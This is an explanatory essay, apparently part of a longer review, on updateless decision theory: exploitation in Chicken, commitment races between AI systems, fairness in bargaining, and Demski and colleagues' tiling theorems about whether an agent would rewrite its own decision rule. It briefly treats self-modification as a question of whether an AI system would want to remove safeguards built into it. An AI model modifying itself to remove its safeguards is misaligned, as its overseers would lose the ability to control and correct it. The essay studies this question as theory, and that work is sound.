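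The agent judges both the old and the new policies by its new beliefs, but assuming it faces this type of opponent. A policy can therefore be best on average and still meet the second condition.

In the earlier game of Chicken, Alice can be exploited whenever her revised prior makes swerving after a dare her best policy. A normal predictor can then dare just to make her think of crazy predictors, who dare regardless of her policy. She swerves and gets −1. If she had been certain to dare no matter what occurred to her, the normal predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

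The normal predictor hasn't told Alice anything false. Crazy predictors may well exist, and he profits because she can't tell whether he is one. Checking that a new idea is reasonable before acting on it would not protect her.

But Alice's open mind is only partly to blame for the loss. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them a probability of 1/2, she would have chosen to swerve after a dare, and a normal predictor would have taken the same point from her. Learning about them halfway through the game only leads her to the policy she would have chosen if she had fully understood the game from the start. A closed-minded Alice does better against normal predictors only because she ignores the danger of meeting a crazy one.

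### The price of being unexploitable

Alice could keep an open mind except when an opponent would profit from it, which Macé and colleagues call *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness*. She follows their ex-ante optimal rule unless switching to a new policy would make her exploitable. In that case, she accepts only policies she would have accepted before her awareness grew.

This rule is more flexible than being closed-minded. The researcher who saw gamma rays coming from his metal sheet could revise his plans as usual, since the sheet has nothing to gain by surprising him. But in Chicken, the rule requires Alice to always dare. The table shows her average result for different values of p, the revised prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

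| Probability of a crazy predictor | Unexploitable rule | Ex-ante optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −9.9 | −1 |

Both rules tell her to dare when p is 0.05. They conflict when p is above 1/10, because swerving after a dare is then the better policy on average, but a normal predictor can exploit it. By swerving, she gets 1 point less against a normal predictor, who would have swerved if she had been firm, and 9 points more against a crazy one.

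The same conflict can occur outside Chicken. It requires an opponent who can teach the agent something that leads it to change its policy in the opponent's favour. The change must harm the agent in the worlds where the opponent teaches it this, yet be best across all the worlds the agent might have been in. An agent that could tell these worlds apart could respond differently in each and avoid the conflict.

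Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal rule because they think the other rule gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice accepts her revised prior and won't follow a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that some opponents will exploit her. The problem would also come up in practice, because meeting a crazy predictor is one way she becomes aware of them.

The last row of the table supports their choice. Only 1 predictor in 100 is normal, but an unexploitable Alice crashes into the other 99 because the normal one could exploit her. She could soften the rule to account for how rare exploiters are, but the ex-ante optimal rule already does this.

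Derek Parfit described a similar cost of firmness in 1984. A man on a desert island enslaves his companion by threatening to blow them both up. The companion could escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats, since the man would then gain nothing by making one. But if the man forgets about the change and threatens him anyway, the companion refuses and they both die. Parfit thought it would be rational for the companion to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it in this case. A strict updateless theorist would defend the refusal if the policy was worth its risks when the companion adopted it.

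### Using information without being controlled by it

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that even very intelligent, updateless agents face a trade-off, though some people hope that updatelessness alone will let them avoid such conflicts. An agent can let its acts depend on a fact in order to respond to its actual situation, or keep its acts independent of that fact so that someone who controls the fact can't steer it. For a single decision and a single fact, it can't have both benefits in full.

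In Chicken, a driver has to use her prior to decide whether it is worse to risk a crash or to let her opponent exploit her. Suppose two drivers each believe, before learning anything about the other, that 95 per cent of opponents will yield to a commitment. Each expects to lose 0.5 by committing to dare, compared with 1 by yielding. Both therefore commit, which is the right choice given their priors, and both lose 10.

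Soto thinks the drivers would face the same problem if they learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything they had learned, so an opponent could influence it. If they decided without relying on what they had learned, they would be updateless again and could not use the information to decide well.

An agent could escape the trade-off if it knew exactly when a fact would be useful. Soto gives the example of an agent that expects to need a remote digit of pi only if a quiz host asks for it. The agent can plan to compute the digit when the host asks, give the answer and then forget the digit, so that it will still pay Omega in a mugging that uses it. But real agents can't list all the situations in which a fact might help or harm them. The trade-off is therefore hardest to avoid with the idiosyncratic facts that an agent learns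 only when it meets a problem.

Demski suggested that an agent could get some of each benefit, for example by paying in some of a series of muggings and refusing in the rest. Soto agreed that this is possible when the same problem recurs many times, but said the agent still has to choose in each case. Demski saw no conflict between their views. Spreading the risk this way seems sensible for an agent that expects many encounters, but it doesn't help the trader who meets Omega once.

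Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on everything it computes but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, which would remove much of the pressure to commit early. The agent would lose money in muggings that use digits of pi, but the commenter expected these to be rare. Soto replied that other agents might not follow the same rule. If some of them commit before thinking, an agent that works out what they have committed to will still find it best to give in.

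### Whether information can harm a rational agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the related timeless decision theory, objected to Soto's essay in a comment. He doesn't think a rational agent should ever have to stay ignorant. On his view, an updateless agent learns by responding to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so learning doesn't put it in conflict with that self. He allows one exception, when someone perversely punishes the agent for learning something. But he thinks the punisher should lose too, because a rational agent would not respond in a way that made the punishment profitable.

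Soto replied that he agreed about learning, and that he had sometimes described updateless agents as scared of information only to make the point vivid for general readers. An agent's real choice is whether and how to let a later act depend on a fact. It has to make this choice using its prior, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior. Two agents with different priors can therefore lock in policies that clash, even if each policy is the best one given that agent's beliefs. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would end up with beliefs, or ideas of fairness, that prevent this.

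Alice's case supports Soto. According to her revised prior, her past self should have wanted her to swerve after a dare, so she swerves, and the normal predictor benefits from having surprised her. If she could distinguish him from a crazy predictor, she could refuse to swerve for him and swerve only for the crazy one, and he would gain nothing. Yudkowsky's answer therefore works much better for agents that understand their opponents than for agents meeting an unfamiliar one.

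Yudkowsky gave a more detailed proposal in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay. In the *ultimatum game*, two players can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would receive just under 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and so would gain nothing by demanding more than $5. If the other player insists on $9, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/9. These demands are unprofitable no matter how early the other player committed to them.

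This is an attractive way to resist bullies because an excessive demand doesn't always lead to conflict. It also limits the harm when honest people disagree about what is fair. Suppose two players are dividing $10. He sincerely thinks he deserves $6, but she thinks he deserves only $4 and accepts his demand with probability 2/3. On average he receives $4 and she receives about $2.67. They lose the whole $10 a third of the time, which is a heavy loss, but much less than if she always refused.

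A commenter objected that the other player could do the same thing one level up, by punishing people whose idea of fairness differs from his own. Yudkowsky's strategy works if the other player adapts to it, but that player may have chosen his own strategy expecting Yudkowsky to adapt. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't reward attempts to outdo each other in this way. The commenter answered that refusing to reward such attempts is already an idea of fairness, which other agents may not share.

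Dai was also less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had thought about the problem since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably avoid these conflicts, but he was less confident that the AI systems people build would be rational in this sense.

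### How common exploiters are

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often a new fact is an honest surprise and how often it is a trap. Let G be what an agent gains by revising its policy when the new possibility is real, and L what it loses by doing so when an opponent is taking advantage of it. If p is the prior probability that the possibility is real, revising is better when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

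In Alice's game G is 9 and L is 1, so she should revise her policy unless normal predictors are more than nine times as common as crazy ones. If she lost 9 instead of 1 by being exploited, she should revise only if crazy predictors were at least as common as normal ones. L is close to zero for most discoveries about nature, because nature doesn't respond to an agent's policy. A sensible agent could therefore be very open to new facts about physics and more guarded with people trying to predict it.

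Kokotajlo proposed something similar in his reply to Dai. An agent could keep learning about the world but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good way to bargain. This would protect it from working out an opponent's threat too early. The delay would not help Alice, who first thinks of crazy predictors when one may already be driving at her.

Exploiting an open-minded agent also requires predicting which ideas will occur to it. If Alice doubts her senses instead of thinking of crazy predictors, she will keep daring, so a normal predictor who dares without being sure what will occur to her risks a crash. If his payoffs are the same as hers, he loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing, so he should dare only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that she will yield. Experiments could test how well one agent can predict another's response to an idea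 it has never had. If such predictions are usually poor, open-minded agents are much harder to exploit.

The number of crazy predictors may depend on how other drivers behave. With the same payoffs, more than nine in ten opponents must swerve for a driver who commits to daring against everyone to do better than one who always yields. If nearly everyone gives way as Alice does, such commitments are advantageous and may spread. A modest number of firm drivers would remove the advantage. Alice treats p as fixed when she compares her policies, so she leaves out this benefit of firmness. But the benefit goes mostly to other people, so it wouldn't justify a crash to someone who cared only about her own results.

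Soto is unsure which kind of agent would do better in the long run. He likens committing early to placing a large bet on one's own prior. Gamblers who stake a limited share of their money tend to survive longer than those who always maximise their expected wealth, and agents that adapt to their opponents might outlast committed ones for the same reason. But adaptive agents might also lose most of their resources to bullies. Simulated populations could show which effect is stronger for a given mixture of opponents, but little could be concluded about the real world without some evidence about which opponents agents actually face.

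### Whether beliefs will converge

Early commitments would do far less harm if agents reasoned their way to the same prior, or to the same idea of a fair division. Richard Ngo suggested that agents could honour the commitments they would have made from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they were or what they valued. Soto replied that several veils might seem equally natural. Any one of them could prevent conflict if every agent used it, but each would favour different agents, so they would have to bargain over which to use. The two systems dividing 10 units have this problem, because A does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B does better under the Nash solution.

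Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate and to trick each other, and he sees no strong reason to expect the gains in coordination to outweigh the gains in trickery.

Kokotajlo notes that different cultures have developed ideas of fairness that let people with conflicting interests get along, and he expects advanced AI systems to do at least as well. Dai replies that people often give in to empty threats, and that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might do the same.

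A more direct test would give bargaining problems to AI systems that different developers had trained separately. The problems should be lopsided, like the one in which B can use only 6 of the 10 units, because almost any standard of fairness recommends an equal split when the parties are in the same position. The systems would also have to commit before seeing each other's answers. If they chose compatible divisions even in unfamiliar cases, Soto's worry about clashing priors would be much weaker. Agreement reached after a long discussion would be weaker evidence, because agents in a commitment race bind themselves before any discussion.

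## Whether an agent would keep its own rule for new facts

An agent that can bind itself before a negotiation may also be able to rewrite the rule it uses for all its later decisions. Proponents of updatelessness often argue that an updateful agent with this ability would use it to become updateless, so it might as well start that way.

### The argument from self-modification

The argument runs as follows:

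1. An updateful agent foresees that it may face a counterfactual mugging. By its present beliefs, a policy of paying is worth $4,950.
2. It also foresees that it will refuse after tails, and so will earn nothing.
3. It can rewrite its own code at little cost, so it makes itself pay.
4. It expects to meet other problems of this kind, many of which it can't describe yet. It therefore replaces its general rule with "follow the policy that is best by the beliefs I hold now".
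5. A rule that tells an agent to replace it is defective, so the agent should have been updateless all along.

The $4,950 figure depends on the agent's belief that the coin will be fair, which is easy to defend. Replacing the general rule requires the agent to trust its present beliefs far more, because it must judge every later decision by them, including decisions about things it currently understands badly.

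Suppose the agent gives Lizard World a probability of 1/2, and the lizards there pay $30 to anyone who would leave a $20 note on the pavement on Earth. The agent will soon learn which world it is in. If it keeps updating, it will pick up the note on Earth, so its expected gain is 0.5 × $20 = $10. If it rewrites itself to leave the note, its expected gain is 0.5 × $30 = $15. So it rewrites itself, and if it turns out to live on Earth, it will walk past the money. The reasoning is the same as in the mugging, and only the quality of the prior is different.

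The imaginary critic in Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* bases his trust in the prior on Ben Levinstein's work about how well different beliefs would guide an agent's later decisions. But the agent with the superstition about strangers' coins would also tend to rate its own beliefs best by that test.

The argument's last step is also too strong. An agent that rewrites itself on Monday will judge its policies by its beliefs on Monday, which reflect everything it has learned so far. This gives it no reason to return to its original beliefs.

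Compromises between the two views have the same problem. An agent that follows Eventual Learning with a ten-week delay will stop paying an Omega who keeps reusing one toss. Before the toss, with the earlier discount of 1 per cent a week, the agent values paying for ever at $495,000 and its own rule at about $47,000, so it would give up a great deal to prevent itself from learning.

### What tiling means

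A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them doesn't want to change them in its later self or its successors, so they repeat like the pattern on floor tiles. Demski and colleagues define tiling through trust. An earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if it can alter the later version and doesn't prefer to. Trust therefore depends on which alterations are available. For example, someone may be content with her future self until she hears of a pill that improves memory.

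Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because a causal reasoner would rewrite itself to take one box if it could do so before the prediction. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, Demski describes tiling as a rather severe requirement that rules out many theories that might otherwise seem good. He also studies it because people who build safeguards into an AI system need to know whether the system would want to remove them.

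Early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why it is harder for such an agent to hand its work to a successor than to approve a single decision. The agent has to establish in advance that every judgement the successor might make will be correct. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the agent would also be vouching for its own reasoning. Löb's theorem, the result behind the Troll Bridge puzzle, rules this out, because a consistent system can prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

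One way around the obstacle is to let the successor think but not act, so that the first agent approves its conclusions one at a time. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code. Another way is to give up proof as the standard. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that probabilistic agents tile.

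### The theorems for UDT

In 2024, Demski wrote that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT. He suspected that an agent with a broad prior would modify itself out of ignorance, and added that if he could see UDT's trouble with learning, a rational agent could see it too. In March 2025, he and his colleagues published several theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

The simplest argument covers UDT1.1, the version that compares whole policies. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could solder in a circuit that makes it pay Omega, or pretend to solder and then pay Omega anyway. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is *fair*, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour are equally valuable. In a fair world, an agent may be punished for walking east, but not for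 the programming language it is written in. UDT1.1 has already considered the policy of pretending, which is worth just as much, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

"Never strictly prefers" allows a tie, so an agent that is indifferent between the two policies might still modify itself. The theorem also holds for any prior. An updateless agent that leaves $20 notes on the pavement to please imaginary lizards satisfies it, because by its own prior it has no reason to change. The theorem counts against Demski's 2024 suspicion, at least for an agent that can compare every policy without error, but not against his view that such an agent may be behaving foolishly.

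Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the theorem because UDT1.1 settles every choice in a single calculation, so an earlier self never has to trust a later one. Real agents have to do new thinking when they reach a new situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed the *Vingean principle*, which requires a tiling result to allow for later selves whose actions the earlier self can't predict. The earlier self must trust them because of what it knows about how they decide.

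UDT1.0, the version that chooses one act at a time, fits this principle better, but an agent using it can earn less than it could. Suppose the agent will press a red or a green button twice, and will forget the first press before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it presses green the other time, then pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green the second time, it would get $10, so it would want to modify itself.

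The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in it also looks at least as good when the agent considers that act alone. Under this assumption, UDT1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it amounts to saying that the agent already thinks well of its own decisions.

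Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT1.0 from five assumptions that say more about how the agent reasons.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT1.0, though it needn't know which acts it will choose |
| Limited self-modification | Each modification forces a single act in one other situation, and that act can't be a further modification |
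| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying itself is worth the same as pretending to, given that the agent would take the forced act anyway |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the act that looks best in one situation also belongs to the best pair of acts for that situation and another |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values leaving an act to its later calculation at least as highly as fixing the best pair of acts now |

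With these assumptions, an agent can trust its later self without foreseeing what that self will do. It reasons that no act it might force on its later self would be better than the one that self will choose.

The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. Suppose the best move is worth 8, and an agent gives its later self a 70 per cent chance of finding it and a 30 per cent chance of playing a move worth 2. Leaving the move until later is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. If the agent can already identify the best move, it will want to force its later self to play it. An agent that expects to make mistakes can therefore fail the assumption.

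The limit on modifications matters too, because replacing an agent's whole rule for new facts would change an unlimited number of later acts. Demski and colleagues think a much looser limit should be possible, but expect some restriction to remain for agents that learn. An agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

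A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes some of the assumptions. Demski describes it as an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026. The earlier theorems treat self-modification as a special kind of act that always works as intended. In the second paper, the agent assigns every act some chance of disrupting its calculations. This is more realistic, since a robot might damage its processor just by walking under a loose roof tile.

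*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a technical note, claims to weaken the chess-like assumption. If an agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The note then uses the theory of bounded inductive rationality to argue that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent gains experience. The proofs need independent checking. Even if they are right, the error can still be large in a problem that the agent meets only once, because the result covers only the average over endless rounds. The argument also assumes a fixed, finite set of acts and observations.

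### Trusting one's later beliefs

The *reflection principle* applies the formula for Alice's trust in Bob to a person's own later beliefs. For example, a woman should give rain a probability of 0.8 today on the supposition that she will give it 0.8 tomorrow.

Suppose an agent is planning a party for Saturday and now gives rain a probability of 0.4. Tonight's forecast will move her to either 0.8 or 0.2. If she trusts her later beliefs, her current probability must be the average of those two, weighted by how likely she is to reach each. So she should give probability 1/3 to reaching 0.8 and 2/3 to reaching 0.2, since 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4.

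Suppose an outdoor party is worth 10 if it stays dry and −10 if it rains, and an indoor party is worth 0. If she decides today, she will choose outdoors, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she waits, she will go indoors after a bad forecast and outdoors after a good one. Waiting is worth 2/3 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 4, which is more than deciding today, so she does not want to bind her later self.

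The principle shouldn't apply to every change of belief. Suppose a persuasive salesman is coming to sell her a charm against rain, and she knows that after an hour with him she will put the chance of rain at 0.05, whatever the forecast. Today she puts it at 0.4, even given that she will later believe it is 0.05, so she would do well to book the hall before he arrives.

In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that fully trusts its later beliefs still wants to stop its later self from acting on them. Before the toss, it knows that if it later becomes certain of tails, the coin will have landed tails. But Omega rewards agents who wouldn't act on that certainty. At the party, nobody pays the guests according to what the hostess would have done under another forecast. An updateful agent can therefore be content with its own rule if it expects its beliefs to improve and its choices have effects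 only after it makes them.

Demski has turned to this kind of case. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring programme, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and studies trust between updateful agents. He models two such agents as logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and asks when the first should trust the second.

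### When the later mind is too large to plan for

The hostess can plan for both forecasts tonight by writing "indoors if the forecast is 0.8, outdoors if it is 0.2". But as with Alice's trust in Bob, such planning works only if the earlier agent can represent every set of beliefs the later one might hold.

The difficulty is easy to see in a logical inductor. Demski and colleagues treat the agent's whole state of belief as its observation, because the evidence of an agent that learns by thinking isn't a short list of things it has seen. A policy then has to assign an act to each possible state of belief. Even if the agent has probabilities for only twenty statements, each rounded to one of ten levels, there are 10²⁰ possible states.

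The inductor can't even assign probabilities to those combinations in the normal way, because it covers only a limited list of statements each day. Suppose today's list has a thousand statements, none longer than fifty symbols. A statement that gives tomorrow's probability for all thousand would run to thousands of symbols, so it can't be on the list. The inductor can still assign a probability to a short statement about tomorrow's probability of rain, but not to a full description of tomorrow's beliefs.

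An agent can trust its later self without such a complete description. A patient can decide to follow her doctor's advice without listing every diagnosis the doctor might make. Similarly, an agent that couldn't write a policy covering everything its later self might believe may still have good reason to think that self will know more, and so leave the decision to it. Such an agent neither follows nor violates a plan chosen using its prior.

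Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished repair proposed by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. He adds rules for the very long statements so that the inductor's possible price lists for tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must average out to today's prices. Each price change then counts as an ordinary update on an observation, which UDT can plan for.

However, the rules permit some strange beliefs. In the party example, tomorrow's probability averages 0.4 if it has a 1/3 chance of being 0.8 and a 2/3 chance of being 0.2, but also if it is certain to stay at 0.4. An inductor could satisfy Eisenstat's rules by being sure that its prices will never change, but it would then have given probability zero to everything it goes on to learn. Demski and colleagues accept that the proposal needs further rules.

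The trader who has never heard of predictors is worse off than the inductor, because her later beliefs will include ideas she can't yet express. The reflection formula needs a statement to which both her present and later selves assign probabilities, and she can't yet assign one to "Omega is honest". She can still expect her later self to understand more, but she can't work out what she should believe about Omega now by averaging the beliefs she might hold later.

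### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An open-minded agent can ask whether to keep its own rule for new facts. Even if it has revised its prior sensibly each time it thought of a new possibility, it may decide that it would do better to fix its policy from now on. Macé and colleagues think an agent following their ex-ante optimal rule would want this only if at least one of three conditions holds.

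*Staying open-minded takes more computation.* Suppose Alice will play a thousand games of Chicken. Rethinking her prior takes computation worth 1 point a game to her, and experience suggests that it improves her result by 9 points in one game out of fifty, an average of 0.18 points a game. She would therefore do better by 0.82 points a game if she kept to a fixed policy.

*The agent expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.* This gives the hostess a reason to settle her plans before the salesman calls. An agent might also know of a sect whose arguments lead most listeners to believe in vengeful lizards. If the agent thinks the arguments work by exhausting people, it may prefer to fix its policy before hearing them.

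*Others treat the agent differently just because it is open-minded.* Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, and so make a more effective commitment. For example, a predictor with little computing power might swerve only when he can verify that Alice will dare. He can check a one-line policy, but not one that depends on whatever might occur to her. He therefore swerves if she is closed-minded, and she gets 0. If she is open-minded, he dares, and she may crash and lose 10 even though she would have dared in either case.

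The tiling theorems don't settle whether an open-minded agent should stay open-minded, because their assumptions exclude all the situations that Macé and colleagues think could make it want to change. Under the fairness assumption, two agents that behave alike must do equally well, however long each spends thinking and however hard it is to predict. This excludes both the resources that computation uses and the predictor with the slow computer. The cases of the salesman and the sect violate another assumption, that an agent expects its later self to choose well.

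Macé and colleagues don't prove that their list is complete. To prove it, they would need to model what an agent believes about the beliefs it will form after its awareness grows, which their framework doesn't do.

### What a theorem would have to cover

To settle the matter, a theorem would have to apply to agents that learn by computing. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that let them guide all its decisions would be reckless. Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with a variant of the mugging in which Omega's coin may have any bias, all equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses.

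Suppose a hundred practice tosses all land tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 1/102, and paying is worth 1/102 × $10,000 − 101/102 × $100, a loss of about $1. If Omega asks only what the agent would do after those hundred tails, UDT1.1 refuses, as if it had updated on them. If the chance of a reward instead depends on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, UDT1.1 ignores the hundred tails and pays.

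An agent that thinks for longer should treat its own calculations the same way and use the results unless someone's prediction gives it a reason not to. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

The theorem would also have to allow for new concepts. Every existing version fixes the list of possible observations at the start, and a policy assigns an act to each. But the trader has to compare keeping her present rule with revising it before she can say what the revision would contain. Demski has suggested treating an agent's prior as part of its current state of mind, alongside its present beliefs. The prior could then change along with the agent's concepts, which would be a form of open-minded updatelessness.

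Finally, the theorem would need a criterion for which revisions of a prior to trust. An agent should welcome a later self that drops a superstition about coins, but not one that treats Omega's coin landing tails as evidence that the right prior favoured tails. If the theorem assumed that every revision was an improvement, the agent would have to accept both, as well as revisions caused by the salesman's charm, but assuming that no revision was an improvement would make the agent closed-minded. Any such theorem also has an agent judge its rule by its own standards, so two agents with different standards for a good prior could each approve of their own rule and still give Omega different answers.
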